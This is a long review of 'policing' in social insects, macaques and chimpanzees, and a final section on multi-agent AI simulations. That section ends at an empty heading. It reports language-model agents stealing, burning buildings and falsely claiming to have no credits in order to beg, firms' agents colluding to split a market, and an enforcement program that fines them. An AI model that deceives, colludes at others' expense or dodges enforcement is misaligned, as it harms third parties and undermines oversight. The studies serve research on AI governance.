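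These tiny figures depend on the assumption that the queen produces 99% of the males when half the workers police, and 100% when all of them do. With k = 1, a policing gene that comes from the father is in every worker, half of the workers' sons and none of the queen's sons, so policing harms it. A policing gene that comes from the queen is in half of the workers, half of the queen's sons and only a quarter of the workers' sons, so policing helps it. Because policing by half the workers is almost as effective as policing by all of them, the harm and the help almost cancel, and a slight rise in output is enough to favor policing.

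If half the workers secured only 75% of the males for the queen, policing would need a larger gain in output to evolve. Assuming that output rises in proportion to the number of police, the formula for large mutations then requires a gain of nearly 7% at full policing, compared with 0.25% in the original case. If policing evolved by many small steps, output would have to rise by about 15% in total for a colony to go from workers mothering all the males to the queen mothering them all. With k = 10, policing could evolve this way even if output fell by about a fifth.

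A gain of 15% may be plausible, since wasp colonies produce much less when many workers lay eggs. But eating a worker's egg does not make her resume work, and Olejarz and colleagues think workers are unlikely to respond to policing within their own lifetimes. Attacking laying workers could raise output sooner than eating their eggs does.

The model also distinguishes whether policing can spread when rare from whether it can resist a gene for not policing once common, which the relatedness argument does not. Police and non-police coexist if policing can spread but not resist such a gene. If it can resist but not spread, the outcome depends on how common policing was at the start. Olejarz and colleagues complain that biologists count policing as support for the relatedness argument when queens mate often, but attribute it to other benefits when queens mate once. So far, biologists have found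 policing in every species studied whose queens mate often, and in about 20% of those whose queens mate once.

### Cheaper males and rival mothers

One such benefit involves the sex of the brood. When the queen has mated once, a worker's relatedness is 0.75 to her sisters and 0.25 to her brothers, so she gains if the colony raises more females. Workers of several ant species kill male larvae, which wastes some of the food already given to them. In *The Effect of Sex-Allocation Biasing on the Evolution of Worker Policing*, Foster and Ratnieks (2001) write that workers seem unable to tell the sex of a queen-laid egg, but a worker-laid egg is always male, so workers who eat one remove a male before the colony has fed him. In their model, selection favors policing at any number of matings if killing a male larva wastes more than 23% of the investment in him. If killing him wastes nothing, the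 threshold returns to 2 matings. The direct evidence that workers kill males comes from ants, so it does little to explain the European hornet.

Workers may also police for the sake of their own sons. In the buff-tailed bumblebee, *Bombus terrestris*, the queen mates once, so a worker is more closely related to her nephews (0.375) than to her brothers (0.25) and loses by replacing a nephew with a brother. She gains if she replaces him with her own son, to whom she is related by 0.5. Zanette, Miller and colleagues (2012), in *Reproductive Conflict in Bumblebees and the Evolution of Worker Policing*, watched and filmed ten colonies for 133.5 hours in total during the phase when workers lay. Workers laid 69% of the eggs, but only about 7% of their eggs escaped being eaten, and workers' sons made up roughly a tenth of the larvae and adult males.

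Of the eggs that were eaten, the queen ate 49%, workers that Zanette and colleagues had seen laying ate 28%, and other workers ate 23%. Dissection showed that many of these other workers were also preparing to lay. Active ovaries were found in 17 of the 22 workers seen eating eggs, compared with 36 of the 96 not seen eating eggs. This fits selfish policing well, but five egg-eaters had inactive ovaries, and Zanette and colleagues can only suggest that they might have laid later.

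The bumblebee data also weaken two rival explanations. In an incubator, 58% of worker-laid male eggs hatched, about the same as the 61% of queen-laid ones, so workers were not policing to clear away bad eggs. There is also little sign that policing raises the colony's output, since an earlier experiment on this species found that worker laying reduced output little or not at all. Zanette and colleagues infer that policing can begin as competition between mothers, before queens evolve to mate often. Relatedness could then maintain it among workers that have no sons.

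In all these accounts the worker has a stake in the result, whether through brothers, a more productive colony or sons of her own. Cape honeybees, a subspecies from the south of South Africa, can be used to test what happens without part of that stake. Their workers can lay female eggs without mating, and a worker is as closely related to these eggs as to the queen's. Beekman, Good and colleagues (2002) therefore expected less policing in this subspecies. *A non-policing honey bee colony (Apis mellifera capensis)* reports their tests of three colonies, one of which did not police. The other two did, so relatedness evidently cannot be the only reason for their policing.

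### How workers recognise an egg

A worker with a reason to police must still know which eggs to eat. Zanette and colleagues moved bumblebee eggs between the wax cells that queens and workers build. Workers destroyed all 24 cells in which both the egg and the wax came from workers, but only 50 of the 67 in which at least one came from a queen. They probably destroyed many of those 50 because the cells were foreign and people had handled them. The difference suggests that queens leave a chemical mark on both egg and wax, and that either mark gives some protection.

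Moore and Liebig (2024) examined how the Florida carpenter ant learns such marks in *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus*. They kept groups of workers without a queen and regularly gave each group queen-laid eggs, worker-laid eggs or no eggs. To test the ants, they offered them eggs and counted how many survived after a day. At the start, 4% or fewer of the worker-laid eggs survived. After nine weeks, 77% survived among ants used to worker-laid eggs, compared with 24% among ants used to queen-laid eggs and 18% among those given none. At least three quarters of queen-laid eggs survived in every group at both times.

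Carpenter ant workers raised without any contact with eggs accepted nearly all eggs, whether queen-laid or worker-laid. Those that had met only queen-laid eggs accepted 65% of worker-laid ones. Ants also learned to accept eggs of another species, and after two weeks' exposure 80% of those eggs survived. The ants apparently have an inborn response to the queen's mark and judge everything else by familiarity, so repeated contact with worker-laid eggs can make workers less ready to destroy them.

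Moore and Liebig doubt that this behaviour is policing. Carpenter ant workers rarely lay when a fertile queen is present. Even without one, they took about 60 days to start, and between 32% and 58% of groups laid nothing in 160 days. Workers might eat unfamiliar eggs simply to defend against foreign brood, in which case any restraint on cheating would be a by-product. But workers may also lay so rarely because policing destroyed their ancestors' eggs, and their present behaviour is consistent with both explanations.

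### Ways of escaping

Some workers escape policing by laying eggs in other colonies. Ratnieks and Wenseleers describe workers of two Asian honeybees, *Apis florea* and *Apis cerana*, that lay eggs in queenless colonies where policing has stopped, so unrelated bees raise their sons. Outsiders also reproduce in queenless Cape honeybee colonies. Moritz, Lattorff and colleagues studied ten that could no longer raise a queen from the old queen's brood. Invading workers produced 19% of the new queens, foreign queens produced 27%, and the colonies' own laying workers produced only 8%.

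Bumblebee workers sometimes kill the queen, who does about half of the egg-eating. Saxon wasp workers may also kill their queen. Bonckaert and colleagues found no queen in 12 of the 23 nests they collected, and they suspect that workers had killed some of the missing queens.

In the stingless bee *Schwarziana quadripunctata*, "dwarf" queens develop in worker cells and so escape control by food rationing. They make up 86% of the queens that colonies raise but head only 22% of colonies, while full-sized queens make up the other 14% and head 78%. A dwarf queen's chance of heading a colony is therefore 4.6% of a full-sized queen's, calculated as (22/86)/(78/14), which is the survival figure mentioned earlier.

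Other workers lay eggs that pass for the queen's. Ratnieks and Wenseleers report this in "anarchistic" honeybees, whose workers lay although the colony has a queen, and in parasitic Cape honeybees. They suggest that the eggs of both may carry a chemical imitation of the queen's mark. Carpenter ants accept marked eggs even from foreign colonies, and earlier experiments saved worker-laid eggs by adding chemicals like those on the queen's. The mark is normally reliable because it is hard to produce. A carpenter ant queen's own eggs acquire it fully only as her colony grows and she becomes highly fertile, and ordinary workers do not become that fertile.

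The Cape honeybee shows what happens when that protection fails. In 1990 beekeepers moved Cape bees to northern South Africa, home of another subspecies, *Apis mellifera scutellata*. According to Beekman, Wossler and colleagues in *Parasitic Cape honey bee workers (Apis mellifera capensis) are not given differential treatment*, the parasitic strain was so harmful because its workers' ovaries develop rapidly in a host colony even when a queen is present, and because the hosts do not destroy the eggs these workers lay. The eggs are female, so the hosts raise more workers that can lay, whereas an ordinary worker's eggs produce only males. Martin, Beekman and Wossler (2002), in *Parasitic Cape honeybee workers, Apis mellifera capensis, evade policing*, report widespread deaths among managed colonies of the host subspecies.

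## How primates stop fights, and whether they punish on behalf of others

Pigtailed macaques are south-east Asian monkeys that live in groups with many adults of both sexes. They fight often, and a few powerful animals police the group, which here means breaking up others' fights without taking sides. A macaque that intervenes risks being bitten, usually to separate animals that are not its kin, whereas a bee that eats an egg takes little risk and may benefit her relatives.

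### Taking the police away

In *Robustness mechanisms in primate societies*, Flack, Krakauer and de Waal (2005) tested what policing does for a group by removing the animals that did most of it. They studied 84 macaques in an outdoor compound at the Yerkes National Primate Research Center in Georgia. On one randomly chosen day every two weeks for 20 weeks in 1998, they shut the three highest-ranking males indoors for ten hours. The males could still call to the group but had little other contact with it. The observer waited two hours for the animals to settle, then recorded the group for the next eight. The study compares 78 hours of observation without the three males to 156 hours when every animal was present.

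When the males were away, monkeys bit more often, and second and third animals more often joined an attack that an intervener had begun. Aggression by interveners became more severe, as did attacks that victims redirected at bystanders. Friendly contact followed 17% of fights, compared with 25% when the males were present. The monkeys also groomed and played less. The remaining animals intervened in much the same ways as before, and none took over the males' role.

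Flack and colleagues conclude that policing also prevents fights from starting, but their totals support this less clearly. The observer counted 1,111 fights with the males present and 570 without them, or 7.1 and 7.3 an hour. Aggressive encounters between pairs, several of which can make up one fight, rose from 15.4 to 17.0 an hour. Because the absent males could not take part, fighting among the other monkeys probably increased more than these overall rates show. Even so, the clearest changes were in how fights spread and ended.

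Removing top males could also cause trouble by opening a contest for their ranks, but the monkeys did not compete for them. If they had, more animals should have hit back when attacked, and more should have attacked their superiors. Instead, the share of aggression that met with aggression stayed at about 28%, and 30 of the 45 remaining adults and near-adults attacked higher-ranking animals less often than on normal days, while only four did so more often. The monkeys became more cautious towards their superiors, so the removals affected more than policing.

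Vets also happened to remove a sick, low-ranking female, which provided a second check. Her absence worsened none of the measures that had worsened without the males. But she is a weak comparison for three powerful males. Three equally powerful males that did not police would have been a better one, and the group had none. The 45 monkeys also lived through the same ten or so removal days, so one bad day could have affected them all, and their data are worth much less than 45 independent tests.

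### Fewer partners for grooming and play

Flack, Girvan and colleagues (2006), in *Policing stabilizes construction of social niches in primates*, used the same observations to ask whether the monkeys' social networks changed when the three males were removed. A monkey that usually grooms these males loses up to three partners when they leave, even if it behaves as before. To account for this, the researchers made a third dataset by deleting the males from the records of normal days. If the real removal days differed from these edited records, the remaining monkeys must have changed how they dealt with one another.

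After the policing animals were removed, monkeys groomed and played with fewer of the remaining group members. They also kept more to partners with a similar number of connections to their own. In the network of animals sitting within arm's reach of each other, a monkey's neighbours were more likely to be neighbours of each other, which suggests tighter cliques. Flack and colleagues suggest that connections spread both friendly behaviour and aggression through a group, since a monkey may join a fight to support a grooming partner. Having fewer partners may therefore be safer when nobody polices.

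They say in their summary that all four networks they studied shrank, but the comparison that allows for the missing males supports this only for grooming and play. The number of partners that monkeys sat in contact with did not change, and the number they sat within arm's reach of rose slightly, if at all.

### Why policing is cheap for a few

The three males and the highest-ranking female could police safely because the rest of the group agreed that they would win a fight. Flack, de Waal and Krakauer (2005), in *Social Structure, Robustness, and Policing Cost in a Cognitively Sophisticated Species*, measured this agreement through the silent bared-teeth display, in which a macaque draws back its lips to acknowledge another as its superior. Within a pair, the same animal almost always gives the signal. The observer recorded 1,218 of these displays in peaceful moments, and each monkey's power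 was then

power = T × H, where H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

T is the number of signals the monkey received, pⱼ is the share that came from group member j, and H measures how evenly the signals were spread. A monkey that receives 40 signals from a single animal has an H of zero and therefore no power. If the 40 signals come equally from 20 animals, H is 3.0 (using natural logarithms) and the monkey's power is 120.

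Agreement matters because fights often involve several animals, and an intervener that only one of them fears may have to fight the others. Power in this group was very unequal. The average score was 81, while the alpha male's was 1,101. The three males and the alpha female made 138 of the group's 189 successful policing interventions. Fighters responded aggressively to 37 of the group's 447 policing attempts, or 8%. When interveners took sides, fighters responded aggressively 14% of the time.

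Among the 12 monkeys with above-average power, power accounted for 93% of the variation in the cost of policing and 96% of the variation in its success. These figures depend heavily on the alpha male, whose power score was about three times the next highest shown in the analysis. Among the 33 monkeys below the average, power explained almost none of the variation in cost. The data are good evidence that a few exceptional animals police at low cost, but they do not establish that each small gain in power lowers that cost.

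Flack and colleagues also built a model of why a group might need such extreme inequality. Two monkeys whose power differs by d fight with probability e^(−rd), since the weaker one yields more readily when the gap is large. If they do fight, the cost is kd, because a larger gap means more harm to the weaker one. The constants r and k set how fast each effect grows. Before any policing, the expected cost for the pair is therefore

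kd × e^(−rd)

With r and k both set to 1, this is 0.16 for a gap of 0.2, 0.37 for a gap of 1 and 0.07 for a gap of 4. Moderate inequality leads to the most damage, because the animals are close enough in power to fight but far enough apart to do harm. A policer that is more powerful than the stronger fighter by g succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−rg), which is 18% for a lead of 0.2 and 95% for a lead of 3. In the model, the damage from conflict falls only when power varies a great deal and a few animals are far more powerful than the rest. The model assumes that these few will intervene and does not explain why.

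Effective interventions occurred in fewer than a fifth of the group's fights, yet removing the males changed behaviour in general. *The role of threats in animal cooperation* (Cant, 2010) reviews evidence that a threat can limit selfishness in a group even if animals rarely carry it out. The macaques may be an example, since on removal days they could still hear the males but had lost the prospect of one stepping in.

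### Chimpanzee arbitrators

Chimpanzees police too, though usually much less. In *Impartial Third-Party Interventions in Captive Chimpanzees*, Rudolf von Rohr, Koski and colleagues (2012) studied a group of 11 at a zoo in Gossau, Switzerland. The zoo had recently introduced new females, and two males were exchanging the top rank. These two males policed 69 of 438 fights and immediately stopped 60 of those 69. They ran between the fighters, stood between them or threatened both, but in 31 cases a male only had to walk up and stay close. Fighters turned on the intervening male only once.

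The chimpanzees might police to keep the group stable, to hold down rivals or to win favour with females. A male who wanted to hold down rivals would be expected to intervene mainly between other males, and one who wanted to keep new females from leaving would be expected to intervene between females. The two males policed fights between females, between males and between the sexes in about the same proportions as these fights occurred. They were most likely to intervene in fights among three or more animals, which fits the idea that they were protecting the group's stability. Rivalry remained a possible motive because the younger male seemed to favour fights between males, although he policed only three of these.

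To separate the explanations, Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues turned to records from three other zoos:

| Group and period | Ranks or membership unsettled? | Fights | Fights policed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gossau | yes | 438 | 15.8% |
| Basel | yes | 66 | 6% |
| Arnhem, first period | yes | 376 | 2.7% |
| Arnhem, second period | no | 365 | 0.8% |
| Chester, first period | yes | 4,000 | 0.2% |
| Chester, second period | no | 256 | 0% |

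Both females and males policed at Arnhem and Chester, which counts against explanations based only on male interests. Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees police more when the group is unstable. The table is consistent with this, but the numbers are small. Chester's earlier rate would give about half an intervention in the 256 fights of the calm period, so seeing none is no evidence of a change. The Arnhem difference is ten interventions against three. The researchers judged stability informally at these two zoos, and the records from both leave out cases in which an arbitrator merely approached, which made up nearly half of the cases at Gossau.

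### Rhesus macaques that take sides

Flack and colleagues expected little effective policing in rhesus macaques, close relatives of pigtailed macaques, because power in rhesus groups seems to be more evenly spread. Beisner and McCowan tested this in seven captive groups of 108 to 197 animals and recorded 5,485 interventions in 1,500 hours. Only 8% were impartial, compared with 28% in the pigtailed group. Even so, groups with more successful impartial interventions in fights among three or more animals had fewer wounds that needed treatment.

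Taking sides could also calm a group, depending on whom the intervener supported. Severe aggression was lower in groups where monkeys more often successfully supported unrelated animals in fights among several monkeys. The predicted rate was 4.11 attacks per animal in the group with the least such support and 1.50 in the group with the most. Severe aggression was higher where monkeys more often backed relatives in fights between two animals. Beisner and McCowan therefore argue that "policing" should include support for an unrelated animal that is losing to a higher-ranking one. Such support does not benefit the supporter's kin or simply help a dominant animal win.

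The risks of intervening fit this distinction. Targets retaliated in 0.7% of impartial interventions, in 7% to 9% of those that supported an unrelated subordinate, and in 46% (253 of 556) of those that supported a subordinate relative against a single opponent. Among low-ranking monkeys, however, impartial intervention was riskier than support for relatives.

The link with calmer groups is based on seven data points, one per group, and the researchers chose whichever of several combinations of interventions fit them best. With so few groups, some combination is likely to fit well by chance. The causation could also be reversed, since it may be easier to intervene successfully in a group that is already peaceful. The pigtailed macaque experiment avoids this second problem because the researchers decided when the police were absent, but it covers only one group.

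All these animals were captive. A monkey that loses a fight in a compound cannot leave, so fights may do more lasting damage there and policing may matter more. However, Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues cite reports that high-ranking wild chimpanzees of both sexes also police in two Tanzanian national parks, Gombe and Mahale. African elephants provide a rough counterpart to the removal experiment. Andrews, Fitzpatrick and Westra (2024), in *Human and nonhuman norms*, cite evidence that older bulls restrain younger ones and that unusual aggression followed when people culled the adult males. Culling does more than remove this restraint, but the evidence suggests that the effect of losing animals that police is not limited to captivity.

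### Retaliation against thieves

Punishment requires singling out an offender, which an animal does not do when it separates two fighters without taking sides. Jensen, Call and Tomasello (2007), in *Chimpanzees are vengeful but not spiteful*, tested whether chimpanzees punish another chimpanzee that steals from them. A chimpanzee in one cage could reach food on a sliding table and could also pull a rope that collapsed the table and sent the food out of everyone's reach. In the theft condition, a second chimpanzee pulled the table to its own cage.

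Chimpanzees whose food was stolen pulled a rope to collapse the table about half the time, according to Live Science's *The Bright Side of Spite Revealed*. Kenneally reports in *Simian crime and punishment* that they also pulled it about 30% of the time when they could merely see food they could not reach, whether or not another chimpanzee was eating it. Much of the rope-pulling may therefore have been frustration, and the theft itself accounts for the remaining 20 percentage points or so.

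Capuchin monkeys are less selective about whom they penalize. *Monkeys express spite toward those who have more* (Hathaway, 2016) describes a Yale experiment in which capuchins collapsed a partner's table even when the partner had done nothing wrong and simply had more food. If capuchins do this outside the laboratory, an animal could not avoid the penalty by behaving well, so the penalty would be a poor way to discourage theft.

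Rhesus macaques may punish others for keeping quiet about food. In 1992 the psychologist Marc Hauser reported an experiment on free-ranging macaques on Cayo Santiago, an island off Puerto Rico. Experimenters left food for a monkey to find and watched whether it gave the calls that bring others to food. Finders called in 45% of trials. When other monkeys caught a finder that had kept quiet, they attacked it more than they attacked finders that had called, and silent females ate less than females that called. Hauser interpreted this as punishment for withholding information. But the attackers also wanted the food, which gave them a reason to attack whether or not the finder had broken a rule. In 2012 the US Office of Research Integrity found that Hauser had committed misconduct in later research. This study was not among the cases, but the finding makes an independent replication especially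 valuable.

These experiments on retaliation do not test the last part of the zoologists' definition of punishment, that the offender behaves better afterwards. According to *Optimizing the social utility of judicial punishment*, some researchers prefer to call such behaviour in animals "harassment", because it often changes the target's behaviour immediately, without clear evidence that the change lasts.

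### Punishing a theft from someone else

If only victims punish, a thief can safely rob anyone too weak to retaliate. Riedl, Jensen and colleagues (2012), in *No third-party punishment in chimpanzees*, tested whether bystanders would make up for this. They worked with 13 chimpanzees that took turns in three roles, in cages around a central space where all three could see one another. National Geographic's *Unlike humans, chimpanzees only punish when they’ve been personally wronged* describes the procedure:

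1. The victim moved five sliders in a puzzle box until food dropped to the bottom.
2. The experimenter opened a flap that let the victim reach the food, and another that gave the thief a rope.
3. If the thief pulled the rope, the food slid away from the victim and towards the thief.
4. The bystander could pull a rope of its own, which opened a trapdoor in front of the thief's cage and dropped the food out of reach.

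The bystander could never get the food, so it had no material reason to act. Some bystanders opened the trapdoor, but no more often after a theft than after the experimenter had taken the victim's food away. It made no difference whether the victim was a close relative or whether the bystander was dominant. When thieves robbed the chimpanzee that had the trapdoor rope, dominant chimpanzees retaliated against subordinates, which shows that they could use the apparatus and were willing to do so on their own behalf.

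The primatologist Frans de Waal accepted that the chimpanzees in the experiment could have punished on behalf of others, but doubted that their failure to do so proved much. He pointed out that apes in the wild rarely have a chance to take away another's food without getting it themselves. He also recalled that early experiments had found no spontaneous helping or imitation in chimpanzees, but better ones later found both. At the time, nobody had published a test of people with the same apparatus. Jensen replied that if chimpanzees do punish on behalf of others, it is odd that researchers see so little sign of it.

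The comparison with direct theft answers part of de Waal's objection, since the apparatus was just as artificial when the chimpanzees used it to retaliate. The comparison does not rule out that they would defend a third party against something worse than losing food. Andrews and colleagues cite reports of chimpanzees protesting and intervening when others attacked infants in their group. The safest conclusion is that chimpanzees do not punish the theft of one another's food. *Responses of chimpanzees to cues of conspecific observation* (2013) reaches a similar conclusion from the wider evidence and considers retaliation by the victim the main social risk for a chimpanzee that misbehaves.

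### Whether animals have norms

Some theorists think a norm requires third-party punishment, because a victim that hits back may only be defending its own interests, while a bystander that punishes must care about the rule. On this view, the trapdoor experiment is evidence against chimpanzees having norms. Research on people often starts from a similar contrast between humans and other primates. For example, *The Influence of Social Relationships on Third-Party Punishment* (2026) says comparisons with other primates have confirmed that only humans punish as third parties.

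Andrews and colleagues object that this builds a disputed theory of human psychology into the definition. They define a norm as an observable, "socially maintained" pattern of similar behaviour within a community. Drinking on a hot day is common but isn't a norm, because nobody treats others worse for not drinking. Either penalties or rewards can maintain a norm, and they may come from the individual directly affected.

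They then describe norms along six dimensions instead of asking whether a species has them. Four concern the individual: how it represents a rule, how well it understands what others are doing, whether it acts with them towards a common goal, and what motivates it to conform. The other two are teaching and punishment. Punishment has three levels, which from lowest to highest are retaliation by the victim, punishment by bystanders, and institutions such as courts. An animal can be high on one dimension and low on another. Swarming Mormon crickets, for example, eat those that stop marching, which keeps the march going without any cricket needing an idea of a rule.

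Andrews and colleagues deliberately use a definition broad enough to include the crickets, though critics may find it too broad, so that researchers can discover which mental abilities support which norms. They acknowledge that the evidence for norms in other animals is so far only suggestive. Chimpanzees that join a new group may adopt its choice of tool material even when their old choice was more efficient, but researchers generally don't know what would happen to one that refused. Vervet monkeys provide better evidence because females treat males according to their conduct, attacking those that stay out of fights with neighbouring groups and grooming those that take part. The clearest case of punishment by a bystander that Andrews and colleagues cite is a male cleaner fish chasing his partner for biting a client.

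This dispute is partly about words, but under either definition it matters whether animals respond to the act itself or only to being harmed by it, and the experiments bear on that question. In the trapdoor experiment, the act was the same whoever the victim was, but only the animal that had lost food responded. A thief in such a group therefore risks punishment only from its victim, and faces no risk if the victim is weaker. The vervet females come closer to enforcing a standard, because they may attack any male that stays out of the fight, though they too benefit directly when the group is well defended.

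### How much punishment cooperation needs

Third-party punishment is scarce, but cooperation may not depend on it. Cheating threatens cooperation only if cheats leave more offspring than cooperators and lower the success of their partners. In *Cheating and punishment in cooperative animal societies*, a 2016 review of insects and of vertebrates that raise their young together, the biologists Christina Riehl and Megan Frederickson found that uncooperative individuals usually do worse than cooperative ones, even where nobody punishes them. Where cheating does benefit the cheat, the benefit often shrinks as cheating becomes more common, which can keep it in check without enforcement. Riehl and Frederickson also suggest that some behaviour that looks like punishment may have evolved before the cooperation it now seems to protect.

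One difficulty is that cheats may do badly because enforcement already works, as it does against egg-laying honeybee workers. This objection applies less to house mice that nurse together, because the females did not punish a partner who had been absent. *No evidence for punishment in communally nursing female house mice* reports that they did not nurse for longer to make up for her absence either, and that punishment seems to play no part in a growing list of species. The males in the macaque experiment controlled fighting but did not punish anyone for failing to cooperate, so that experiment is not a counterexample. A group can need somebody to stop its fights and still cooperate without punishment.

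### When intervening pays

The house mouse study suggests that punishment evolves more easily where dominance is pronounced, because subordinates are unlikely to strike back. It proposes that partners in more equal societies may instead negotiate over their contributions. Even low-risk punishment must bring the punisher some benefit. *Optimizing the social utility of judicial punishment* argues that dominant animals have the most to gain from punishing, since they control food and breeding and so receive most of the benefit when others cooperate.

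When an animal stops a fight, the whole group benefits from the peace, including animals that did nothing to bring it about. The policer may still gain enough to justify a little effort or risk, because it too needs grooming partners and allies. Some interveners gain more directly. Male fallow deer step between fighting rivals, which hinders the rivals' rise in rank. Rhesus macaques that supported an unrelated subordinate against a single opponent during the mating season were more likely to mate with the animal they had helped. Beisner and McCowan counted 769 interventions, 14% of the total, in which the intervener outranked its target and stood to gain no such advantage in rank, mating or friendship.

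The new females at Gossau were large and high-ranking enough to police, but never did. Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues offer several explanations. The other chimpanzees may not yet have accepted the newcomers' authority, and the females soon had infants, which made approaching a fight more dangerous. The females may also not yet have regarded the group as their own, and so had little reason to stop its fights.

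## Policing among AI agents: power, cost and shared interests

In this section, policing means that a platform, a designated enforcer or the agents themselves stop a selfish act or take away its proceeds. Macaques that police fights can do so safely because the rest of the group already accepts that they would win a fight. An online platform has a similar advantage, because it can suspend an AI agent's account or block its payments and the agent cannot retaliate. Agents of equal standing are more like low-ranking monkeys, which take a risk when they step into a fight.

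### Ranks and rules among equals

Artificial agents can develop ranks that nobody designed. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) trained 300 populations of six simple agents each. The agents learned by trial and error from the points they scored. They met in random pairs, and each chose to fight or yield. If one fought and the other yielded, the one that fought gained 5 points and the other lost 2. If both fought, each lost 10.

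The agents settled into stable ranks, but which agent ranked highest was arbitrary, and the 300 populations produced 248 different hierarchies. The ranks became weaker when the researchers added noise that hid the opponent's identity. A subordinate that challenged its superior usually lost 10 points instead of 2, so every agent above the bottom rank helped to enforce the order. Two experienced agents could pass a hierarchy on to four untrained ones. A median of 80% of the relationships among the newcomers matched the original hierarchy, compared with 50% expected by chance.

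These agents defended only their own rank. They met in pairs, so none could intervene between two others. The experiment therefore reproduces the agreed ranks that macaque policing relies on, but not the policing itself.

Language-model agents of equal standing have so far policed one another poorly. In the public goods game of *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), as in the human version, punishing another player reduces the punisher's own payoff. The agents in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* cooperated no better when they could punish. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed and wrote their own rules. In 30 runs, they never proposed that members pay to punish one another. In nine of the ten runs with a public goods game, they proposed penalties from an administrator, but the simulation had no administrator, so agents could ignore the penalties.

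In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five equal agents shared a fishery and could vote to fine a member for an excessive catch or expel it. Any law they passed took effect, so they had the power to police one another, but they voted down laws they had written that would have saved the group.

Giving one agent more power does not solve this by itself. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, had four agents draw money from a shared pool over 12 rounds. Whatever they left doubled after each round, up to a limit of $120, and the pool collapsed if less than $12 remained. In some versions one agent moved last and had extra rights. These are the results for six models, with five runs each:

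| Version | Rights of the dominant agent | Runs in which the pool lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Equals | none | 27 of 30 |
| Boss | moves last, with the same limit as the others | 14 of 30 |
| King | moves last and may take everything left | 7 of 30 |
| King who announces the pool's size | may also misstate the size to the others | 4 of 30 |

The king could take but could not penalise anyone, and nobody had asked it to keep order. It had a stake in the pool, since a collapse ended its own income too. That stake was enough to keep GPT-4o's pool going in all five runs of the simple king game, but GPT-5's pool never survived. An agent with power over others therefore needs a task and limits as well as a stake, unless its designers are confident that it will restrain itself.

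### Societies with no standing police

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five simulated towns for 15 days to see how agents would govern themselves. Every town had ten agents and the same roles, rules and starting resources. Four of the towns each used a different model for all ten agents, and the fifth mixed the four models. Agents needed energy to survive and paid for it with credits, which they earned mainly by presenting their achievements for a vote. They could also punch one another, steal credits and burn buildings, though the rules prohibited all three.

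The towns had a police station, but agents could only file complaints there. To penalise an offender, an agent had to propose a sanction at the town hall and win 70% of the votes. Under the founding constitution, four of the ten agents could therefore block any sanction. The crime totals for the single-model towns come from the company's own account, Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*:

| Model | Punches, thefts and arson | Agents alive at the end |
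|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 237 or 352 | 3 |

The paper and the company's post give different totals for the mixed town. The Grok agents all died within about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents hardly harmed one another but failed to look after themselves, and died within a week.

The Claude town shows that a group can avoid violence without police, at least for two weeks. However, Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 cases in which its agents begged for credits by falsely claiming to have none, more than in any other town.

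In the mixed town, two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes in the paper's count. One of them, Flora, twice burned the home of a Claude agent called Kade. On day 10 Kade threatened Flora and stole from it twice. Akkil and colleagues treat Kade's behavior as a sign that agents absorb the norms of those around them. It also looks like a victim retaliating where nobody else will act, as chimpanzees do. Flora burned 12 buildings on day 12, so the retaliation did not improve its conduct.

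The high crime rates partly reflect the instructions. Every agent had to maintain its "influence", and the prompt listed punching and intimidation among the ways to do so, though it classed physical violence as criminal. The conflict mediator agent had instructions to create conflict, including by physical confrontation. The figures also come from one run per town, though the researchers say that repeated runs had similar outcomes. They used cheaper models instead of each company's best. No town had a police agent, so the study cannot show how much crime one would have prevented.

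### A designated enforcer in a simulated market

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested an enforcer. Two language-model agents ran rival firms that could each make two products, and chose how much of each to sell in every round. The firms could raise their profits by dividing the market, so that each sold mostly one product and left the other to its rival. Earlier research had found that language models drift into this arrangement without being told to collude.

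The offence here is that the firms cooperate at their customers' expense. Macaques benefit when others keep the peace among them, but both firms lose when someone breaks up their arrangement. Neither has any reason to police the other, so an outsider has to do it.

The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the agents simply maximised profit. In the second, their instructions also contained a written ban on collusion. In the third, a program applied published rules. It used fixed thresholds to look for signs of collusion in the firms' output and market shares, and responded in steps:

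1. A warning.
2. A fine of 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, rising with repeated offences, and never less than $200.
3. Suspension from the market for a set number of rounds.

A firm could also earn credits towards lower fines by returning to competitive behaviour. Each condition had 90 runs across three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs. The researchers graded collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe).

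| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The ban alone made little difference overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it than without it. Enforcement reduced collusion in all six pairings, but the program had to act in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. In a honeybee colony, by contrast, policing is effective and very few workers try to lay eggs.

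Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues state the condition for deterrence as

pS ≥ Δπ

where Δπ is the extra profit per round from colluding, p is the chance that the enforcer detects it and acts, and S is the expected loss from the penalty. If collusion brings in an extra $100 and the enforcer catches half of it, the penalty must cost at least $200. A worker bee that eats an egg can take away only what the layer would have gained from that egg, which is why policing in large colonies has to be almost perfect. A fine can exceed the gain, so an enforcer of AI agents can miss many offences and still make them unprofitable.

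The researchers measured collusion by the same two features that the enforcement program watched for, market concentration and firm specialisation. The results therefore show that the agents changed what the program was measuring, but are weaker evidence that customers benefited. Total profits fell by 16%, which is consistent with more competition, but the fines also lowered profits. The researchers chose the fines and credits by trying out several versions, although they fixed the rules before the runs they report. The market was also much simpler than a real economy and had only two firms.

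### What the enforcer and the offender have at stake

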